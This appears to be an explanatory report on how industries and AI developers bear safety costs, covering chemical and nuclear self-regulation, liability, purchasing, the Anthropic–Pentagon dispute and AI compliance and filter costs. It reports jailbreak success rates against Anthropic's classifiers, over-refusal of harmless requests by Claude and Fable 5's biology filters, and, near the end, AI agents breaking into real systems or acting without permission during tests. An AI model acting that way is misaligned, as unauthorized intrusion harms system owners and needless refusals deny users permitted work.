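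The auditors may have been checking the wrong thing. They certify that a company has a system for managing safety and pollution, but a company can have an excellent system on paper without cutting its emissions. The checks are also infrequent. DNV's *RC14001 & RCMS*, a guide from a company that does the audits, says the simpler of the two certificates lasts three years, with no compulsory audits in between. Auditors visit the headquarters and a sample of sites. The association sets the criteria for choosing auditing firms, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Illustrating Progress & Performance*, although a national standards body supervises the firms.

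The association still presents the code as a success. It reported in *Cutting Emissions and Conserving Resources* (2025) that members had reduced hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. A year earlier, *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* showed a 2% increase since 2017, while the number of facilities reporting such pollutants had grown by 14%. Neither document compares members with similar companies outside the code, a comparison in which members did poorly in the 1990s.

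### Inspectors from rival power plants

American nuclear power companies faced much the same problem after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Another accident anywhere in the country could have turned the public and regulators against all of them. That December they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), whose founding chairman described each operator as a hostage of every other.

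Every American nuclear utility belongs to INPO. *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), from the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, examines INPO as a possible model for oil drilling and describes its inspections. At the time, 26 utilities ran 66 nuclear sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. A team of about 20 people studied a site's data for two weeks, then spent two weeks there. About a third were permanent inspectors, and the rest were on loan from the industry, including some from other companies' plants for just that inspection. They watched operators at work and in simulators, and INPO discouraged them from simply ticking off a list of requirements.

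INPO then gave each site a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives in private and revealed every site's grade. An executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain the grade to the others on the spot. About 40% of sites received a 1, and none had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

Chief executives had to attend a meeting on the evaluations, according to Claims Journal (2010). Michael Morris, chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was happening at the company's two nuclear units but was less sure about its coal-fired ones. Electric utilities were not especially careful in general. They also had a voluntary plan for handling toxic coal ash, and federal regulators had stepped back from regulating the ash. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of it.

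A poor grade brought a nuclear plant higher insurance premiums as well as embarrassment. INPO also reported serious problems to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can close a plant. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice given the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. In its first 15 years INPO also persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay opening them until they had fixed specific problems, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

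Some members challenged INPO during its first five years, and the industry gave it more authority after a review by senior executives, according to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. James Ellis, who later ran INPO, still described self-regulation as "not perfect and not sufficient".

### Did INPO make reactors safer?

Reactors became more reliable. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, the median number of unplanned automatic shutdowns per reactor fell from 7.3 in 1980 to zero in 2000 (*The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry*, 2020). Over the same period, the median capability factor, roughly the share of its maximum output that a plant can produce, rose from 63% to 91%.

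It is hard to know how much of this INPO caused. The NRC was also changing its oversight, and operators were gaining experience with reactors that had been fairly new in 1980. The trade association itself gives the NRC some of the credit. Every operator joined INPO. That makes its standards hard to undercut, but it also means researchers can't compare members with non-members, as they can for Responsible Care.

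Utilities also had less reason to cut corners than chemical companies did. King and Lenox point out that there were few utilities and that government regulation limited competition between them. INPO's early success is therefore weak evidence that a shared standard can hold under intense competition.

A better test came when utilities sold many of their reactors to independent power producers, whose profits depended more on the market. Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* found that safety did not get worse after the sales and in some cases improved. Lei and Tsai's *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019) corrected problems with the data and methods in this research and found a much smaller and less significant effect. The improvement is therefore doubtful, but neither study suggests that the new owners neglected safety.

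The economics of reactors probably helped INPO. A reactor that shuts down unexpectedly has no electricity to sell, so some of the work that prevents accidents also raises profits. A chemical plant gains no comparable benefit from cutting its emissions. A harder test for INPO would be an expensive precaution that never improves a reactor's output.

### Standards that cross borders

INPO can call on a national regulator, but no world regulator can close an airline or a chemical plant. In aviation, governments have partly filled this gap by controlling access to their own markets. Under a 1944 treaty, countries recognise each other's certificates for aircraft and pilots if they meet agreed minimum standards. The UN's aviation agency audits how well each country supervises its airlines but can't ground them. A country with a valuable market can bar those airlines from flying there.

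Since the 1990s, the FAA has assessed whether foreign aviation authorities meet international standards. If an authority does not, its country's airlines can't add flights to the United States. The FAA downgraded Mexico in 2021 and restored its top rating in 2023. In between, Mexican airlines couldn't open new American routes, while their American competitors could keep expanding in Mexico. Because airlines are penalized for their government's failures, they have a strong reason to want a competent regulator at home.

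Mutual recognition also saves manufacturers from paying for the same tests in every country. But one regulator's mistake can spread to the others. Foreign authorities relied heavily on the FAA's certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, so the flaw the FAA missed reached their markets too. After the crashes, European regulators reviewed the aircraft themselves before letting it return to service.

The political scientist David Vogel argued that a large market with strict rules can raise standards elsewhere even without a treaty. He called this the California effect, after the state whose tough limits on car exhaust spread to other parts of the United States. Companies that export to the strict market have to meet its rules anyway, while competitors that sell only in their home country avoid the cost. Exporters that might have opposed regulation then have a reason to support the same rules at home,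 because their competitors would have to meet them too.

South Korea in 2013 and Turkey in 2017 adopted registration laws similar to REACH, the EU's main chemicals law. That fits Vogel's prediction, but both countries had other reasons to act. Turkey was bringing its laws into line with the EU's because of their customs union and its bid for membership. South Korea had discovered that toxic humidifier disinfectants had killed many people.

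The United States also exports a lot of chemicals to the EU, but it didn't copy REACH. When Congress rewrote the main American chemicals law in 2016, it left regulators with most of the work of assessing substances already on the market, which REACH requires companies to do. American manufacturers can comply with REACH for what they sell in Europe and follow lighter rules in their own very large market.

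A strict market has even less influence on other countries' factory rules, such as limits on emissions. Foreign companies can sell chemicals in the EU without following the EU's factory rules, so exporters gain nothing by asking their own governments to copy them.

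## How do liability, insurance and public purchasing change the incentive?

Voluntary codes and strict foreign markets give a firm little reason to be careful when its carelessness mainly hurts people other than its customers. Courts can make such a firm pay for the harm, and insurers and large customers, including governments, can also make carelessness expensive.

In the earlier price example, a unit cost 90 to make without a safety measure and 93 with it. Suppose that skipping the measure causes an average of 5 in harm per unit. If courts make the careless firm pay for all of that harm, its cost rises to 95 and the careful firm can charge less. If only half the victims win compensation, the careless firm's cost is 92.5, and it has the advantage again.

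Many victims don't win their lawsuits, because it is hard to prove what caused an injury. *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?* (Philipson and Sun, 2007) gives the example of Vioxx. Many patients who had heart attacks while taking it already had other risk factors, so juries struggled to decide whether the drug was the cause.

### When the damage is larger than the firm

Liability also weakens when a firm could cause more damage than it can pay for. Suppose a firm worth 1 billion runs a 1% risk each year of a disaster that would cost other people 10 billion. A precaution costing 30 million a year would remove the risk. The expected harm is 100 million a year, so the precaution is worth buying. But the firm can't lose more than the 1 billion it owns, so its own expected loss is only 10 million a year, and it saves 20 million a year on average by skipping the precaution.

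A firm worth 100 million would pay no more than 1 million a year to avoid the same disaster. Liability therefore restrains firms with the fewest assets the least, and they can undercut larger rivals that take more care. This fits the finding that, after the FDA relaxed its oversight, medical devices became safer mainly when their makers had plenty of assets.

Compulsory insurance can restore the incentive. If the firm must carry 10 billion of cover, an insurer that can check whether the firm takes the precaution will charge at least 100 million a year if it doesn't and very little if it does. Spending 30 million on safety then gives the firm a net saving of about 70 million. But an insurer that can't tell careful firms from careless ones has to charge both the same, and the firm again gains nothing by being careful. The insurer also needs some idea of how likely the disaster is. If nothing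 like it has ever happened, insurers may refuse to sell that much cover at any price the firm could pay.

### Nuclear insurance and its cap

In the 1950s, private insurers would cover only a fraction of what a serious accident at an American nuclear plant might cost. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. As amended, the law requires the owner of a large reactor to buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more than that, every reactor owner must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, whoever was at fault. With around 95 reactors, the insurance and contributions together provide roughly $15–16 billion. The law caps the industry's liability at that level and leaves Congress to decide how to compensate any remaining victims.

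The shared layer gives owners a direct financial interest in each other's safety. A company with ten reactors could owe nearly $1.6 billion for an accident at another company's plant. This helps explain why nuclear companies accepted tough inspections by their own industry body and chemical companies did not. However, no accident has triggered the shared payments. Three Mile Island cost the insurers only about $71 million.

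Abolishing the cap, which critics call a subsidy because reactor owners don't pay for the worst accidents, might change less than they hope. Unlimited liability means little to a company that would go bankrupt long before it had paid. Japan sets no limit on what a nuclear operator owes, yet Tokyo Electric Power couldn't pay for the 2011 Fukushima disaster, and the government took control of the company the following year. Official estimates of the total cost, including dismantling the plant, exceed 20 trillion yen, or well over $100 billion.

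### Do lawsuits improve products or stop them?

The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo have found evidence both for and against companies' common complaint that the threat of lawsuits discourages new products. In a 2017 study of medical malpractice law, they found that inventors patented fewer medical devices after American states limited the liability of doctors and hospitals. The fall was largest in fields where patients sued most often. A doctor who fears a lawsuit will pay for a device that makes mistakes less likely, so weaker liability reduces the demand for safer technology.

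In medical implants, by contrast, liability reduced innovation. Vitek, a small maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its products failed, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the material. DuPont had earned very little from each implant and won almost all the cases, but defending them was expensive. DuPont and other large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) used difference-in-differences and found that innovation in implants fell sharply, while the suppliers' risk had no significant effect on patents for the materials.

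Vitek's bankruptcy shows how liability can fall on the wrong firm. Vitek designed the implants but had run out of money, so claimants sued DuPont, a supplier with plenty of money. DuPont could make the implants safer only by refusing to supply material for them, which was also its cheapest response. In 1998 Congress gave suppliers of implant materials a defence against most such lawsuits.

Actual lawsuits seem to have a narrower effect. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo's study of leading medical device companies, found that firms introduced fewer new products in the categories where patients were suing, even if they had not been sued themselves. But the decline did not spread to other kinds of device, and the companies did not patent less. They apparently kept doing research but became more careful about what they sold. Whether that is good depends on how many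 of the missing products would have been dangerous, which a count of new products can't show.

Small aircraft provide a test of how removing liability affects accidents. American production fell from about 18,000 aircraft in 1978 to fewer than 1,000 in 1994, and manufacturers blamed much of the decline on lawsuits over planes they had built decades earlier. Congress then exempted them from most lawsuits over aircraft more than 18 years old. The economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok (2012) compared older and newer aircraft before and after the change, and found that ending the manufacturer's liability reduced the probability of an accident by about 14%.

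Their explanation is that owners became more careful once they could no longer expect the manufacturer to pay. Owners retired some old planes, flew less at night, and more often filed flight plans and wore seat belts. The study is good evidence that liability can make users less careful, but weaker evidence about manufacturers, because they could not redesign planes that had left the factory 18 years earlier and still faced lawsuits over new ones. Liability may therefore still do some good where the manufacturer controls most of the risk, as with a drug or an implant, even if it does harm where the user controls most of the risk.

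### Paying for approval and for lawsuits

A drug company has to satisfy the FDA before it sells a medicine and can still face lawsuits afterwards. Philipson and Sun argue that this can make customers pay twice for the same safety. Suppose the threat of lawsuits would lead a company to test a drug on 500 patients, but the FDA requires 2,000. The company tests 2,000 whether or not patients can sue, so the lawsuits raise its costs, and therefore its prices, without making the drug safer.

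Philipson and Sun cite research by Richard Manning on how much liability added to the price of the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. The whooping-cough part cost almost nothing to produce but attracted numerous lawsuits, so Manning estimated the cost of liability by comparing the vaccine's price with that of a version without that part. By his estimate, liability rose from 15% of the vaccine's price to about 90%. In 1986 Congress set up a compensation fund, paid for by a small tax on each dose, and required injured patients to apply to it before suing the manufacturer. Each maker of a given vaccine pays the same tax per dose, so the fund turned an unpredictable risk into a common cost. But the tax doesn't reward care, because a maker with a better safety record pays no less.

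Philipson and Sun built a model of the drug market to estimate what companies and their customers might gain from an exemption from liability. If liability makes up 5% of the cost of producing another unit, abolishing it would benefit consumers by 4% of sales and producers by 1%. If it makes up half of that cost, the gains would be 66% and 15%.

The larger figures are hard to believe. The model assumes that sales rise by 1.25% when the price falls by 1%. At that elasticity, a profit-maximising company charges five times its production cost, so liability equal to half of that cost is only a tenth of the price. But prices would have to fall by nearly half for consumers to gain the equivalent of 66% of sales, which implies that companies cut their prices by several times what they save.

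The argument also depends on companies doing no more than the FDA requires. Philipson and Sun say that companies seldom run extra trials, but the later government cost study found that, on average, they run more final-stage trials than the FDA normally requires. Some of those extra trials may be for marketing, but fear of lawsuits could explain others. Philipson and Sun accept that liability may be more useful once a drug is on sale, because a regulator then finds it harder to monitor the company. Merck's handling of the evidence about Vioxx would be an example. The case for an exemption is therefore strongest for specific activities that a regulator already checks closely, such as manufacturing.

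### What a government can demand as a customer

A government can set safety conditions on the products it buys without passing a law that binds the whole market. Every company that wants the contract has to meet them, so all bidders face the cost, and the contract helps pay for it. Companies that don't want the business can ignore the conditions.

The United States used public purchasing to promote car safety before it had national safety standards. In 1964 Congress told the General Services Administration, which buys the federal government's vehicles, to set safety requirements for them. These covered features such as padded dashboards and energy-absorbing steering columns. The government bought less than 1% of the cars sold in the country, but manufacturers began to fit some of the features to ordinary cars too, presumably because making a separate version for such a small customer would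 have been inconvenient. In 1966 Congress made national standards compulsory, and the first set drew heavily on the purchasing requirements.

It is hard to say how much the government's purchases contributed, because public anger about road deaths was also growing and carmakers could see that legislation was likely. But by the time regulators had to write rules for everyone, manufacturers had already worked out how to meet many of them.

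Purchasing can also make up for weak regulators. In 2001 the World Health Organization began to assess HIV medicines for UN agencies, in a scheme called prequalification that later covered many other products. Its experts review a manufacturer's data and inspect its factories. UN agencies and large aid funds use the WHO's list to decide what to buy for countries whose own regulators may be unable to do these checks. A manufacturer that fails can lose a very large market. In 2004 the WHO removed from its list several HIV drugs made by the Indian companies Cipla and Ranbaxy after finding problems with the laboratory studies behind them. The scheme has much less influence over medicines that patients buy for themselves, since a manufacturer can sell those without the WHO's approval.

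The best evidence that private buyers follow public ones comes from construction. Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel (2014) studied Californian cities that required new municipal buildings to meet LEED, a private standard for green buildings. Although the requirement didn't apply to private developers, those in the cities that had it adopted LEED more often than those in similar cities without it. More local building professionals also qualified in green construction. Once architects and suppliers had learned the standard for public projects, private customers could hire them without paying for them to learn it.

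Cities that adopt green policies probably also have residents who like green buildings. Simcoe and Toffel tried to allow for this by matching similar cities, but residents' preferences may still explain some of the difference. Private developers also had their own reasons to build green, such as lower energy bills and easier marketing, so a safety measure that mainly protects strangers might not spread as readily.

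The Pentagon's cybersecurity programme shows roughly what such conditions cost. Since the end of 2017, contractors that handle sensitive information have had to meet 110 security requirements. At first they mostly certified their own compliance, as chemical companies did under Responsible Care, and a 2019 audit found that they did not meet the requirements consistently. In November 2025 the Pentagon began to phase in the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, under which many of these contractors will need a certificate from an outside assessor every three years.

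The Pentagon put the cost of the programme at about $4 billion a year, spread over more than 200,000 companies. It estimated that an outside assessment and the related paperwork would cost a small company about $105,000 over three years and a larger one about $118,000. Per year, that is 0.7% of sales for a small company with annual sales of $5 million and less than 0.01% for a larger one with $500 million. The estimates exclude the cost of the security measures themselves, because contractors were already supposed to have them. A small firm that does only a little defence work may decide that the certificate isn't worth the money, which would leave larger contractors with fewer competitors.

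### When the customer objects to the safeguards

A government can also use its purchasing power against safety measures. In 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic because the company would not lift two limits on how the military could use Claude. The two sides still disagree about whether the blacklisting was a reasonable decision by a customer or a punishment.

*Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a Northern District of California ruling, recounts the events that led to that lawsuit and one other. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The terms governing the Pentagon's use always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system selects and attacks targets by itself. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

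That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law wasn't written with AI's surveillance capabilities in mind. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. The order required AI companies to give up certain safeguards to sell to the department, whereas the car requirements of the 1960s had required manufacturers to include safety features to sell to the government.

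On February 24 Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders that their concerns were understandable, but that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised them. He gave the company three days to agree. When it refused, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. Around the same time, OpenAI announced a deal to supply AI to the Pentagon.

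The Pentagon's central argument is that a military has to know its software will work during an operation. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. There was also a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation then under way overseas. A Pentagon official said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits.

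The California court found less to worry about in the same events. It noted that Claude had refused some prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and that Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. Anthropic's chief executive had told the Pentagon before the blacklisting that the company did not object to the overseas operation. Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing the two limits on the military's version of Claude, and could not directly see how the military used it. The Pentagon conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque.

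The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so the case went to two courts, which reached opposite conclusions. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. She pointed out that Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the limits, days before he called it a threat to national security.

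On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. That law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that someone will "sabotage", "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise manipulate" a system. The majority decided that this doesn't require bad intentions, because what matters is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court. The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulating AI.

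Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at covert sabotage. She wrote that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). On her reading, the Pentagon could refuse to buy Claude but couldn't use this law to blacklist Anthropic.

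On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch.

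A safeguard can cost a firm much more if a customer blacklists it than if the customer only stops buying. The 2025 agreement was worth at most $100 million a year to Anthropic. The company told the California court that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, at least 20 times as much. More than 100 business customers had contacted it, worried about the designation, and one partner had switched to a rival's model for its work with the FDA. The forecast comes from a company trying to win a lawsuit, and Judge Lin blocked the broadest measures in March, before they had taken full effect. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the D.C. Circuit described the financial risk as "relatively contained" when it declined to suspend the other designation in April.

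Even if Anthropic wins both cases, it may not get the Pentagon's business back. Judge Lin accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier, so it can keep preferring companies that agree to any lawful use. If every leading AI company insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have to accept them or settle for a weaker model. But Hegseth could find other suppliers, so the limits put only Anthropic at a disadvantage.

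## What does safety cost AI developers, and have cautious ones lost ground?

Losing the Pentagon as a customer was an unusually public consequence of a safety policy. Safety measures mostly burden AI companies in less visible ways. Companies employ people to test models and write reports, run filters on conversations, refuse some harmless requests, and sometimes hold back a model. Researchers and the companies themselves have quantified some of these burdens, but most of the figures are forecasts or come from a company describing its own work.

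### Complying with AI laws

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated what the law would cost developers of large models. The Future Society is a non-profit that wanted strict rules. Its memo based the estimate on Article 28b, the European Parliament's draft rules for general-purpose AI, the strictest version then under negotiation. Article 28b would have required developers to test their models with help from outside experts, document them, and set up a quality management system.

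For the smallest model in the study, the researchers assumed that a company would need five people on San Francisco salaries for three months, in addition to its existing safety testers. That came to about €362,500. Outside evaluations added €101,000, and documentation and quality management added €360,000. Larger models take longer to test, so the researchers extended the internal testing by a third for each tenfold increase in training compute (the number of calculations used to train the model).

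| Training compute | Investment per model | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ calculations | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| GPT-4 (about 2 × 10²⁵) | €457 million | €1.0 million | 0.22% |
| 10²⁶ | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The largest model needs about 33 times the investment of the smallest, but only 1.7 times the compliance spending. The draft law would therefore have burdened smaller developers most, just as REACH registration burdened small chemical companies most.

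The shares look low partly because the investment includes buying the chips. Hardware makes up about nine-tenths of the figure for GPT-4, and a company can reuse it. If the same chips trained four models of that size, compliance would cost about 0.7% of the investment in each. The estimate also leaves out the safety testing that companies already did, the cost of fixing any problems found, and any delay. It is also three years old, and the EU adopted a different text.

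Rinehart (2025) argued in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, that official estimates of compliance costs may be several times too low. For a new risk assessment rule in California, the state's official estimate was 120 hours per business in the first year, while Rinehart obtained estimates of 400–580 hours. For a proposed federal reporting rule on the largest AI models, the official figure works out to 333 hours per company, and Rinehart's highest estimate was 1,140.

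Those higher figures came from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, which Rinehart asked to act as compliance officers and guess how long the work would take. ChatGPT's guess for the federal rule was 280 hours, below the official figure, and its range for the California rule started at 90 hours. Rinehart calls all of these estimates "heroic". They are a reason to distrust the official numbers, but they don't show that the real cost is higher.

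Even if The Future Society's estimate were five times too low, compliance would cost 1.1% of the investment in a model like GPT-4 and about 0.35% of the investment in the largest model. For the smallest model it would cost nearly 7%, which is a serious burden for the developer.

There are few better estimates for newer laws. The EU published a voluntary code of practice in 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, the code includes no cost estimate, only a statement that managing the largest risks "merits significant investment of time and resources". *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) uses the same chatbot method to estimate that complying with New York's RAISE bill would take 1,070–2,810 hours in the first year and 280–1,600 hours a year after that. The bill covered models that cost at least $100 million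 to train. At an assumed $200 an hour, even 2,810 hours would cost less than 0.6% of what it takes to train one such model.

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, so nobody has yet measured its cost. California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The California Legislature's analysis estimated that the law would cost the state's justice department low millions of dollars a year, but taxpayers pay that, not developers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it is too early to say in detail how the new laws will affect how companies manage risk.

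Some estimates are much higher. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites a 2021 estimate that complying with the AI Act could account for up to 17% of an AI system's cost, and another of up to €400,000 for some types of system. Germany's statistical office estimated an initial cost of about $600,000, then $100,000 a year, for a "high-risk" system, a category that includes hiring software. Such systems can be cheap to build, so compliance can be a large share of their cost. A €400,000 compliance cost is about 17% of the cost of a €2.4 million system, but only 0.02% of the cost of a €2 billion model.

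The penalties differ much more than the costs. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that New York cut its maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. If complying costs about $1 million, a company that cared only about money might risk a single fine of that size instead.

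The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2, 2026, according to Mondaq's *New era of compliance in the EU for large general-purpose AI models*. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million. A 1% chance of paying that amounts to an expected cost of €3 million, which is more than €1.4 million of compliance costs.

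Companies can also refuse the EU code. ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* reports that Google and OpenAI agreed to it but Meta did not, complaining of measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Meta must still obey the Act itself, so refusing the code saves it only part of the cost.

Paperwork may get cheaper as AI improves. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) expect AI agents to run safety tests, compile transparency reports and correspond with regulators. They suggest that lawmakers could delay a law until automation has brought the cost of complying below a set level. But an agent can't physically guard a data centre, and a company that withholds a product still loses the sales.

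### Filters on every conversation

Anthropic runs classifiers, smaller AI systems that check conversations for dangerous requests, such as help with making a biological weapon. Running a model with the first version took 23.7% more computing power than running the model alone. That version cut the success rate of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%, but it also refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*. The increase, about 19 refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, is small enough to be due to chance.

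Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a version that adds only about 1% to the computing required. A small detector checks the internal calculations that Claude makes while writing an answer and normally discards. If it finds signs of a harmful request, it passes the conversation to a larger classifier. In a month of real use, the system refused 0.05% of harmless requests. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it and found one serious weakness, but no method that worked across many questions.

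The price example from the start shows how much this improvement could be worth. Suppose computing power made up the whole price of an answer and Anthropic alone passed on the cost. At an elasticity of 4, Anthropic would lose about 4% of its sales if its price rose 1%, and more than half if its price rose 23.7%. The real losses would be smaller because computing power is only one of a company's costs.

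The fall from 23.7% to 1% also shows that an early measurement can be a poor guide to how much computing power safety will require later. One design along the way blocked many more jailbreaks but needed 50% more computing power, until the engineers limited it to suspicious conversations. The 1% figure excludes the research that went into the system.

### Paying in lost answers

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos 5 model, with much broader filters. The company's tests had shown that the model could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks and could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Anthropic therefore redirected almost all biology questions to a less capable Claude model.

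According to *It blocked us at 'hello'*, Anthropic said these safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Some of the blocked requests may have been dangerous, and Anthropic did not say how many, so this figure is not a rate of wrongful refusals. It also can't be compared directly with the 0.05% above, which counts harmless requests rather than sessions.

An August update cut the number of biology questions that Fable 5 handed to the weaker model by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). But the filters still covered virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists and drug developers couldn't use Fable 5 for their research. Anthropic considers biology and medicine AI's greatest opportunity to do good, so it was giving up a large market, even if only temporarily.

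Anthropic also charges customers for requests that its biology filters block, to make probing the filters for weaknesses more expensive. Its restriction on using Fable 5 to develop rival models annoyed users because they couldn't see when it applied. Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible, telling Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff".

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collects outside testers' measurements of how much these filters reduced Fable 5's performance. Vals AI, a testing company, scored the model at 75.14% overall when the weaker model answered the blocked questions, and at 74.92% when every refusal counted as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, counting refusals as failures lowered its score from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th.

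The average loss is tiny because most of the tests have little to do with biology or cybersecurity. Similarly, American air pollution rules had a modest average cost for manufacturers but a very large one for makers of organic chemicals. A software company may hardly notice Fable 5's filters, while a drug company may have to use something else.

The filters also slightly widened the lead that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had over Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed by itself, against 23.8% for GPT-5.5. With the tasks that the weaker Claude model took over included, Fable 5 scored 22.0% and GPT-5.5 scored 24.0%, so GPT-5.5's lead grew from 1 to 2 percentage points.

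These results measure the effect of filters around a model. Training a model to refuse harmful requests could also weaken its reasoning, but these tests can't detect that. Testers would need two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. Outsiders couldn't even compare Fable 5 with Mythos 5, because Anthropic had not released Mythos 5 to the public.

### Weeks of delay

Anthropic estimated that waiting for better biology filters would have delayed Fable 5 by "weeks or months", so it released the model with crude filters and improved them later. It accepted that the crude filters would block some answers, which suggests that it thought a delay would be worse for it.

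Developers have delayed other models. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, to allow more time for safety tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). A company can't take such a model back once people have copies, so it has more reason to test it before release.

In June 2026 the US government delayed or restricted models from both leading companies. Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI postponed GPT-5.6 while American officials reviewed its security risks. The government also applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which barred Anthropic from offering them to foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time,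 so it cut off access for everyone.

In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had "critical" hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company slowed work on the model until it had the right safeguards.

Both companies also paused some training that summer, after their AI agents broke into real computer systems or acted without permission during security tests. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that OpenAI's models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

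| Date | Delay | Length | Who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | OpenAI's open-weight model | about three weeks | OpenAI |
| June–July 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | several weeks | OpenAI, after the US government raised concerns |
| June 12–July 1, 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 withdrawn | 19 days | US government |
| August 2026 | Development of OpenAI's Astra | no end date given | OpenAI |
| Summer 2026 | Some OpenAI training | two weeks | OpenAI |
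| Summer 2026 | Training of unreleased Anthropic models | several weeks | Anthropic |

Most of these delays lasted weeks. If America leads China by six to nine months, as David Sacks estimated, a two-week pause by every American company would shrink the lead by about 5–8%. That assumes each week of pause sets progress back a full week, which is probably too pessimistic because researchers can do other work during a pause.

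Safety also takes up the time of people who could be building products. Nolan reports that, starting in April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work. The Future Society had assumed that complying with the EU law would take five people three months per model. If the 150 engineers stay for a year, their work will amount to 120 times the labour assumed for one model. Some of that work protects Anthropic's own business, so not all of it counts as safety spending. But a company's compliance spending is still a poor measure of its total spending on safety.

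### What companies promise if rivals cut corners

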